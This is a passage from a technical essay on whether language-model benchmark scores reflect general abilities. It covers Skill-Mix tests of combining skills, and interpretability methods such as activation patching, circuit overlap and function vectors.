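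He supports this with a statistical model that uses a logit transformation to undo the S-shaped curve in the scores and lets a language model's size influence each factor. The dominant factor then split, leaving three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But the transformation alone had split it in almost the same way, so the split doesn't show that modelling size removed a false general factor. The new factors also still correlate with size, with R² values of 0.379, 0.554 and 0.416.

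Kearns ran a more direct check before fitting these models. He predicted each score from parameter count and correlated what was left over. Doing the same with compute would reduce the correlations in the invented example from 0.8 to zero. In Kearns's data, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of the agreement between tasks remains. It could reflect a shared ability, or differences in scale that parameter count misses, since two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. Kearns says that his results do not establish causes, and suggests intervening on the circuits inside models as a next step.

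Model size may also affect which tasks are grouped together. Kearns's three main factors begin to rise at successively larger model sizes. The first includes counting objects and evaluating simple formulas, the second includes detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third includes keeping track of objects as people swap them. Scores that start to improve at the same model size will tend to correlate, even if models solve the tasks in unrelated ways.

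### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would dominate benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work to improve, but the scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all. The contingent world resembles the eight-benchmark example, with developers' effort in place of compute.

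AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI regards its "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's models are very good at agentic coding, which the company has focused on, but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries to be stronger evidence, though it acknowledges that such training might also improve other abilities.

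In the deep world, progress on familiar benchmarks should carry over to tasks that nobody trained for, whereas in the contingent world, general scores keep rising only while developers keep investing in each area.

Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark of an unusual skill, to see whether its scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

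### What a true match would require

Damage to the parts of an individual offers another kind of evidence. According to van der Maas and colleagues, critics of the bonds theory pointed out that brain damage sometimes impairs one very specific ability. If every test used a large sample of the same bonds, damage should impair many abilities at once. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, have since defended the theory. With language models, researchers can inflict the damage deliberately by ablation, and the competing explanations of a general factor predict different results:

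| Why scores rise together | Effect of disabling the parts that one benchmark uses |
|---|---|
| Every benchmark uses one general ability | All scores fall |
| Benchmarks use overlapping sets of small parts | Several scores fall, by amounts that depend on the overlap |
| Separate processes helped each other develop during training | Only that benchmark's score falls |
| More compute improves separate mechanisms | Only that benchmark's score falls |

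The same reasoning applies to narrower factors. If a mathematics factor corresponds to a mechanism, benchmarks that load on it should depend on many of the same parts of the model, and a benchmark that loads on a different factor should depend on few of them. Comparing unrelated benchmarks is essential because any two tasks in English will share the parts that process English. Some overlap also occurs by chance. If researchers picked 10% of a model's attention heads at random for each of two benchmarks, the two sets would share about a tenth of their heads.

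Ablation results should match the benchmark groups too. Disabling the parts that researchers found with one mathematics benchmark should lower scores on other mathematics benchmarks, and should harm reading or general knowledge no more than disabling the same number of random parts does. The benchmarks should also fall into the same groups among models of similar scale. Otherwise, researchers may be looking for the mechanism behind a factor that only reflects model size.

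Finally, the pattern should recur in many models, preferably from different families, because a factor describes a population and a single model might match the factor's benchmark groups by coincidence. The mechanism must also work better in models that score higher on the factor. If it worked equally well in all of them, it could not be what the factor measures, even if ablating it separated the benchmarks into the same groups.

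## What do tests of combined skills add to benchmark factors?

Some researchers compute a capability factor from correlations between scores and name it afterwards. Others start with a list of named skills and test whether a model can use several at once. These tests can detect a failure that factors may miss, where a model has two skills but fails a task that needs both.

### How Skill-Mix works

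In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) compiled 101 language skills, such as metaphor and spatial reasoning, and 100 topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it almost certainly appeared in a model's training data. A program draws k skills and one topic at random. The model receives a definition and an example of each skill, writes a short text on the topic that uses all the skills, and then gets one chance to improve it. The final text may have at most k − 1 sentences. A second model grades it, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit, so full marks are k + 3 points.

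In one case with k = 3, the topic was sewing and the skills were metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts) and modus ponens (the argument form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). The model compared stitches to notes in a symphony and then changed the subject to birdsong. The grader accepted the metaphor and the red herring but found no modus ponens.

Each model tried 100 combinations three times, and the best attempt counted. GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations at k = 2, 68% at k = 3, 52% at k = 4, 36% at k = 5 and 29% at k = 6. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 53% at k = 2 to 4% at k = 5, and Llama-2-70B-Chat fell from 28% to 2% between k = 2 and k = 3. If GPT-4 had used each skill correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would have scored 94% at k = 2 and 86% at k = 5. Its actual score of 36% at k = 5 suggests that fitting several skills into a short text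 is difficult in itself.

The scores depend heavily on the grader. GPT-4 graded these, but when Llama-2-70B-Chat did the grading, its own score at k = 2 rose from 28% to 90%. Five language researchers who graded the same texts differed from one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4, so human grading wasn't clearly better. The scores also probably overstate how well a model combines skills in general, because Yu and colleagues discarded candidate skills that combined poorly with others, such as situational irony.

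Some models ranked differently on Skill-Mix than on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen-14B-Chat beat Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K, MMLU and a programming test, but scored only 16% to Llama's 28% when combining two skills (k = 2). Yu and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained their models for the leaderboards. If so, a general factor based on those benchmarks would overrate such models. However, Skill-Mix also rewards writing text that meets set requirements, which the other benchmarks hardly test, so the rankings could differ even without such training.

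### Could a model memorise the answers?

With 101 skills, there are 101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 / 120 = 79,208,745 sets of five. Multiplying by 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion combinations. That seems far too many to memorise, but training corpora are also enormous, and Yu and colleagues allow for one with 50 billion sentences. Whether a model has seen a combination depends on how often the skills occur:

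expected appearances of one combination = pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

Here pₛ is the average frequency of a skill, pₜ the average frequency of a topic and L the number of sentences. Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and estimated upper limits of 0.0144 for pₛ and 0.0022 for pₜ. With these limits, a combination of four skills and a topic should appear up to 4.7 times in the corpus, a combination with five skills up to 0.07 times, and a combination with six up to 0.001 times. The model could therefore have seen at most about 7% of the combinations at k = 5. On this harder version of the test, which also gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of combinations at k = 5 and 8% at k = 6. Even if it had memorised the whole corpus, more than a third of the combinations it succeeded on at k = 5, and nearly all of those at k = 6, would have been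 new to it.

The result at k = 5 is fragile. The formula assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs, and the argument would fail if combinations were twice as common as the formula implies. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) puts the chance of a combination appearing in training at 11% rather than 7%, and notes that GPT-4 might have had a larger corpus. The sample was also small. Yu and colleagues seem to have obtained the 12% by dropping every combination with a common skill from the original 100, which would leave about 39 combinations and about five successes. The argument is safer at k = 6, where combinations would have to be 80 times as common as estimated for it to fail, but there are even fewer successes.

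### A theory of skill combinations

Yu and colleagues designed Skill-Mix partly to follow up a theory of why larger models should be better at combining skills. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) describes a graph that links pieces of text to skills. Each text is linked to k skills, drawn at random, that are required to understand it. A model understands a text if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it. For example, a text might say that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the model must identify who feared violence. Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on texts that require it, and competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that require both.

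The theory assumes that prediction improves with scale. Some prediction error is unavoidable because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. The rest, called excess loss, roughly halves when parameters and training text both increase tenfold, which takes about 100 times as much compute. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on the questions fall in proportion to excess loss.

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Those texts might all require the same few skills, which would leave the model incompetent at them. Random links limit how far this can happen. Arora and Goyal prove a result that can be written as

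H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ ‖ α)

where θ is the share of texts with mistakes. When the inequality holds, all but a fraction α of the skills have mistakes in at most a fraction βθ of their texts. H(θ) is an entropy that measures how many ways there are to choose the texts with mistakes. D measures how unlikely it is that a share αβ of their links would lead to the worst skills, when chance would give α. With θ = 0.1 and 16 skills per text, at least 80% of skills have mistakes in no more than about 24% of their texts. With two skills per text, the inequality guarantees nothing.

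If the model is scaled up until it makes mistakes on only 5% of texts, it has the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller model had for single skills. This follows from joining the texts in twos. Each double text requires 32 skills, or 16 random pairs, and at most 10% of double texts contain a mistake. These are the same numbers as before, with pairs in place of single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale extends the guarantee to sets of four. The model cannot have seen most of these sets in training, because 10,000 skills form about 400 trillion sets of four.

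### Which assumptions are doubtful?

The most doubtful assumption is that texts are linked to skills at random. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that complex skills often build on simpler ones and that some skills tend to occur together. If legal texts required much the same skills, a model's mistakes could be concentrated in those skills. Arora and Goyal allow separate clusters of text for subjects such as science and news, but they still draw skills at random within each cluster.

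The assumption about questions is also strong. Arora and Goyal prove that suitable questions exist, but the questions in their proof only require picking which of two lists contains the next word. They concede that multiple-choice questions are a poor test of irony, since one of the answers would explain the irony. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on the theory, still assumes that multiple-choice questions can test understanding.

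The theory also includes no account of how a model combines skills. A model counts as competent on a pair of skills if it answers correctly on texts that require both, however it does so. The guarantee covers only texts like those in training, whereas in Skill-Mix a model must write texts that combine skills in unusual ways. Skill-Mix is therefore only a loose test of the theory, and its results support the theory only partly. With two skills (k = 2), the Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 5%, 22% and 28%, but with three skills the 70-billion model scored only 2%, below the 13-billion model's 5%.

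*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) sorts skills into levels and links them at random. It makes a large assumption of its own, that a model can combine the skills for a task if a chain of links connects them. By a standard result for random graphs, the share γ of skills in the largest connected group satisfies γ = 1 − e^(−cγ), where c is the average number of links per skill. The chance that five given skills all belong to that group is γ⁵, which is 0.3% when c is 1.2, 32% when c is 2 and 74% when c is 3. A model that learns links gradually could therefore improve rapidly on combined tasks, though the improvement is smoother when a task draws on several levels.

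### Teaching a model to combine skills

Zhao and colleagues found that training can improve combination separately from the skills themselves. They had GPT-4 write texts for Skill-Mix, kept the 13,957 that earned full marks, and trained Llama-2-13B-Chat further on them. The table gives its share of full marks on literary and rhetorical skills:

| Texts used for further training | One skill | Two | Three | Four |
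|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| One skill each | 87% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 88% | 50% | 12% | 1% |
| One, two or three skills | 89% | 51% | 24% | 8% |

Training on single skills made the model much better at them but no better at combining them. Training on pairs and triples improved its performance on combinations of those sizes and on sets of four, which were not in the training data. It also helped the model combine skills from other categories, such as logic and common sense, that it had been trained on only one at a time. The share of full marks on combinations of three such skills rose from 4% to 37%.

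Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. It may partly have learned what a good Skill-Mix answer looks like, since the training texts used the same format as the test. However, the improvement remained when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the grader. The effect also varied between models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, training on single skills alone raised the score for pairs from 18% to 43%.

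### Newer models

The models in those experiments date from 2023, but newer models still have this difficulty. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures a "compositionality gap", the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it can do every step separately. (A two-step question might require finding a book's author and then that author's birthplace.) In the Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion models. The gap was smaller in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It was 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures come from four tasks with 100 examples each, so small differences mean little.

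*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a starker contrast in small models, including ones with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On digit tasks that needed two skills, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4% when the model used a single call, and between 88% and 100% when it used two. Yet median accuracy was 100% when the models combined the same digit skills with operations they had met in training. Both studies suggest that models have particular trouble doing two things in one pass, and that separating the steps removes much of it.

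Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to practice problems, can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it could not. Models first learned separate operations in finite-field arithmetic and then practised chains of three to five problems, which helped only if the earlier training had included some two-part chains. The paper acknowledges that earlier work reached the opposite conclusion. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that practice on two-part problems helped with three-part ones, much as Zhao and colleagues found with language skills. But according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills helped little with harder tasks that also required a new skill, or with the same tasks in everyday language.

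### Tagging existing benchmark questions

Researchers can also look for named skills in existing benchmarks. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o solve 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks step by step and label the skill used in each step. They grouped questions with the same label into "skill slices", 278 of which contained at least 100 questions. Other models judged 94% of the labels they checked to be relevant, and people judged 96% to be relevant in a smaller check.

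GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had overall accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of one another, but they differed more on individual slices. Gemini was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Some gaps like these would arise by chance. If the models' errors were independent, the largest of several hundred gaps could reach almost 18 points in slices of 100 questions. However, errors on the same questions are probably correlated, which would make chance gaps smaller.

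A test on other questions gives better evidence. Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to the model that had done best on other questions requiring the same skills, which raised accuracy by about 3% over using any one model. The slices therefore add some information about each model's particular strengths, but not much beyond overall accuracy.

A low score on a slice doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill, because the questions usually require other skills too. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned individual solution steps into questions about one skill and asked each model the same question five times. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills with low slice scores (correlation −0.675). In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and Akhtar (2026) address the same problem statistically. They use language models to identify the skills in each question, then fit cognitive diagnosis models,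 which psychologists use to infer a person's skills from right and wrong answers. They report that the resulting profiles predict answers to unseen questions better than average scores do.

### Named skills and factors compared

Unlike factors, named skills can reveal a limit that all models share, such as being able to combine two skills but not three. A test can also vary the number of skills combined while keeping the list of skills the same, which separates difficulty with individual skills from difficulty combining them.

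The weakness of named skills is that someone has to choose them. Wikipedia has separate entries for metaphor and red herring, but that doesn't make them separate abilities in a language model. GPT-4o produced 128,000 distinct labels for Moayeri and colleagues' questions, which is an implausible number of abilities for a model to have. Factor analysis can partly check whether two named skills are distinct. If scores on both always rise and fall together across models, the scores are no evidence that the skills differ. They could still be separate skills that improve together with scale, as in the example of eight benchmarks with no shared mechanism.

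Neither method shows which parts of a model produce its answers. A label describes a step in GPT-4o's solution, and another model may reach the same answer differently. A model that puts a metaphor and a red herring into one sentence might use a separate mechanism for each, or a single mechanism for writing text that meets a list of requirements. To find out which, researchers have to intervene inside the model, for instance by combining circuits or adding function vectors, which are activations that cause a model to carry out a task.

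## How are skills located inside a model, and how specific are the parts found?

Researchers usually locate a skill by running a model on two nearly identical prompts and looking for the parts that make its answers differ. These parts generally matter for the task. It is harder to show that they are specific to it, and whether they seem to be depends heavily on what counts as a part.

### Activation patching

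Suppose we give a model two prompts: "86 + 15 =" (answer 101), which researchers call the clean prompt, and "86 + 16 =" (answer 102), which they call the corrupted prompt. For each prompt, they compare the model's scores for the two answers by subtracting its logit for 102 from its logit for 101. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. In this invented example, the difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one.

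In activation patching, the researcher runs the clean prompt again but replaces one attention head's output with that head's output on the corrupted prompt. If the difference falls from 4 to 1, the head must carry information about the second number that the model uses. If the difference stays at 4, the head doesn't matter for this contrast. Patching disrupts the model less than setting the head to zero, because the replacement comes from a real prompt.

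The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both prompts contain 86, so a head that only copies the 86 to later positions gives almost the same output on both, and swapping one output for the other changes almost nothing. The same is true of any part that only recognises the prompt as an addition problem.

### Attribution patching

Patching requires a separate run for every part, which soon becomes expensive. GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 connections between its components, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

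effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

Here a is a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. Suppose the head's output consists of two numbers, 2.0 and 1.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 and 1.5 on the corrupted one. They change by −1.5 and 0.5. If the gradients are 1.8 and −0.4, the estimated effect is (−1.5 × 1.8) + (0.5 × −0.4) = −2.9, close to the true effect of −3. The calculation takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every component.

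Researchers score an edge, meaning a connection from one component to a later one, by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

The estimate can be wrong when the gradient changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose the logit difference rises by 2 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the difference by 2. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, instead averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. The average gradient between 0 and 3 is ⅔, and multiplying it by the change in activation, −3, gives the correct effect of −2.

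The comparison covered six tasks in GPT-2 small. In subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", plain attribution patching produced useless circuits until it had selected 1,000 edges. EAP-IG did much better, but it isn't always a good substitute for real patching. On a task where the model must work out who received a gift, circuits from both gradient methods recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching soon passed 80%.

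### Circuits, faithfulness and overlap

To find a circuit, researchers average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the parts by the size of their effect, and keep the top ones. They usually include parts that push towards the wrong answer, since these are also involved in the task. They then test the circuit by running the clean prompt with everything outside the circuit set to its corrupted state. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that survives:

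F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

In this formula, m is the full model's logit difference, m_∅ is the difference when every part is corrupted, and m_C is the difference when every part outside the circuit is corrupted. In the addition example, m is 4 and m_∅ is −4. If m_C is 2.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 0.85, which is a common target. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that lower the logit difference.

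Researchers often compare two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of parts they share divided by the total number of different parts in the two circuits. If an addition circuit and a reading circuit have 100 parts each and share 40, they have 160 different parts between them, so their overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. A 25-part circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-part circuit also has an overlap of 0.25 with it, so the overlap alone doesn't show whether one circuit contains the other.

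Overlap also depends on circuit size. Two circuits that each contain a randomly chosen share p of the model's parts should overlap by about p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the parts and 0.01 for circuits with 2%. This random baseline is weak, however, because even unrelated tasks share some general-purpose parts.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

Li and Subramani (2026) tested this directly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks. The tasks included two-digit addition, Boolean logic, finding the recipient of a gift, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a science exam. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with components (attention heads and feed-forward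 blocks) and once with individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks.

| | Whole components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Overlap between circuits for different tasks | 0.56 on average | At most 0.19, except between the two halves of ARC |
| Extra damage from ablating a task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

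The last row compares two ablations. The researchers set the activations in a task's own circuit to zero and measured how far accuracy on the task fell, then did the same with the other five tasks' circuits. When circuits were made of whole components, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, whereas with circuits made of neurons, ablating the task's own lowered it far more. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

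The component result is less surprising given that feed-forward blocks score high on every task and there are few of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 feed-forward blocks, and in Gemma 2 2B it contained 24 of the 26. Removing nearly every feed-forward block would disable most skills, whichever task the researchers had used to select the blocks. Gemma's circuits also had to overlap, since any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and for finding the recipient were identical.

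Smaller selections, however, suggest that some whole components are fairly specific to addition. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, ablating the addition circuit hurt addition more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did in most models. When they ablated only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. The other five tasks had no such task-specific set of components.

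The neuron circuits are specific, but they describe only a small part of what happens on any one example. Most of the neurons that matter for 86 + 15 may not matter for most other additions. In the task of finding the recipient, for example, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined this task in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns so that it can describe each activation with only a few of them. Removing the 256 features common to most examples had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from example to example.

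In Gemma 2 2B, such features were about as specific as neurons but more consistent. On average, 17% of an example's features belonged to the task circuit, compared with 9% of its neurons. Most of that difference came from addition, where the figures were 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

The parts found also depend on the attribution method. Li and Subramani repeated the work with relevance patching, which computes the gradients by different rules. At the component level, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Both methods showed the contrast between components and neurons, though relevance patching gave slightly more specific component circuits (a gap of 5.4 points). This contrast is therefore more reliable than a list of the parts in "the addition circuit". The study covers only small models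 and tasks with short answers, so circuits for longer reasoning may behave differently.

### The shared feed-forward backbone

Edges are a finer unit than components, because two tasks can use the same component but connect it to different parts of the model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared edge circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of their tasks were formal, which means they concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five were functional and required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. In people, language and reasoning seem to use largely separate brain regions, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models had developed a similar division.

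Each circuit was just large enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, which took between 0.7% and 3% of the edges on average. The median overlap between tasks was 0.11, which is low but about ten times what random edges would give. Formal tasks overlapped only a little more with one another (0.15) than with functional tasks (0.11). The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Three tasks that require tracking a situation also overlapped more than most, at 0.27 on average.

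Yet every feed-forward block was in every circuit. Nearly all the edges common to all the tasks connected one feed-forward block to another, and they spanned the full depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues call this shared network an "MLP backbone". Because it isn't confined to the early layers, it can't simply be a stage that processes the prompt before separate modules do the rest. Its function is still unclear, as feed-forward blocks seem to have several roles, including storing facts.

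Excluding the backbone from the analysis cut the circuits to half their size or less, but their median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The same tasks still overlapped the most.

### Shared parts and shared function

Two circuits can share many parts without being able to do each other's tasks. To check for this, researchers measure how faithful one task's circuit is on another task. In the 2024 study of GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that cross-task faithfulness correlated strongly with overlap, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges.

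Much of that correlation comes from pairs of circuits that are almost the same or almost entirely different. In the middle range, overlap is a poor predictor of how well one task's circuit works on another task. The circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show this difference. It also counts every part equally, although a few edges, such as the one from the input to the first feed-forward block, are often essential.

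The two measures can support different conclusions about the same tasks. In the 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues found little sign of a division between formal and functional language when they measured overlap. But when they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The division was clearer for circuits of components or neurons than for circuits of edges. Even among formal tasks, one task's edge circuit performed another task poorly, with a median faithfulness of 0.11, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between formal and functional tasks.

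### One task, several mechanisms

The methods so far assume that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that finding a faithful circuit is not evidence for this assumption. The paper uses two tasks, arithmetic and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, then says what box D contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. Yet a single circuit found from a mixture of the two datasets scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits.

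In the mixed circuit, 28% of the edges were in both original circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two, but someone who looked only at its faithfulness might have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item, and compared 136 pairs of circuits from three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did.

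| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

The overlap is almost the same whether both circuits transfer or only one does, which is further evidence that moderate overlap predicts little. The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Its circuits vary with the position of the item the model must retrieve. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the eighth, and the circuits for those two positions had an overlap of 0.41. By contrast, all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, as did three of the five arithmetic pairs.

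Some tasks that seem to require one skill may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by their attribution scores, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right, because one-way transfer between variants of a task could also mean that one variant requires everything the other does and a little more.

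### Joining circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested whether joining two circuits produces a new ability, as it might if circuits were self-contained modules. They trained a 58-million-parameter model to edit strings of symbols and found a circuit for each of ten operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, repeating it in full, or echoing it (writing the string and then its last symbol again). They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one.

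Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do the echo task alone, but joined together they got 78% of echo examples right. The reverse circuit was also joined with the swap circuit, which swaps a string's first and last symbols. Together they got 33% right on a task that moves the first symbol to the end. On reversing a string, the reverse circuit scored up to 96% alone but only 45% when joined with the swap circuit.

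Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of some modularity. However, the full model could already do the echo task, and a joined circuit is larger than either of its parts, so it may simply restore machinery that neither part had in full. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit would help test this. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the joined circuit may shift the activations into a state in which the model performs echo, which differs from carrying out two operations in turn.

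The copy circuit gives stronger evidence of reuse. It was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others. The circuits for echoing, repeating and swapping could all copy strings, but the copy circuit couldn't do their tasks. This is what one would expect if those operations relied on copying and added something to it. But high overlap did not guarantee shared function here either. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet did worse on one another's tasks than many other circuits did.

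### How the unit changes the answer

Two tasks can overlap fully, partly or not at all in the same model, depending on whether we compare components, connections or neurons. Suppose both tasks use components A, B, C and D. One uses the connections A→B, A→C, B→D and C→D, and the other uses A→B, B→C, C→D and A→D. Their component overlap is 1 because they use the same four components. Their edge overlap is 0.33 because they share only two of the six distinct connections, A→B and C→D. If they also use different neurons inside each component, their neuron overlap is 0.

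Whole layers are too coarse to distinguish skills. If a researcher replaces the entire residual stream after any layer, at every position, with its values from a corrupted run, the rest of the computation is identical to that run, so every layer appears equally important for every task.

The same choice affects the test of whether a benchmark factor matches a mechanism. Li and Subramani's component ablations lowered scores across tasks, as if all the tasks relied on one general ability. Their neuron ablations mostly hurt the task the neurons were taken from, as separate mechanisms would lead one to expect. Removing most of the feed-forward blocks would damage almost anything a model does, so the component result is poor evidence for a general ability. The neuron result is better evidence that the tasks differ, but a strict enough standard would count even two addition problems as different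 skills.

Anyone who claims that a model uses the same skill on two benchmarks therefore needs to specify the unit, the size of the circuits and the attribution method. The claim is more convincing if the circuit found for each benchmark can also perform the other benchmark's task.

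## Do task vectors and function vectors encode a skill or only name the task?

A circuit is the set of parts of a model that carry out a task. Some researchers look instead for a single activation that makes the model do the task. If they copy such an activation from a prompt with examples of antonyms into a prompt that contains only the word "hot", the model will often answer "cold". The activation may only specify which task to do rather than encode the skill itself, just as the heading "Multiplication" on a worksheet names the task without explaining how to multiply.

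### How to extract a function vector

A model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For instance, a prompt might contain the pairs "big: small" and "early: late", then end with "hot:". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the end of such a prompt. Their procedure has five steps:

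1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, keeping only those it answers correctly. Record each head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "big" might go with "late". The examples no longer show what the task is, and the right answer becomes less probable.
3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. If "cold" goes from 0.10 to 0.25, the score is 0.15.
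4. Average each head's scores over all prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues built each task's vector from the outputs of 10 of the 448 attention heads. They used the same 10 heads for every task, so only the outputs differ. To use a vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

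Like the question-reading heads in the earlier invented example, these heads could matter for every task without producing a capability factor.

### Task vectors in activations and in weights

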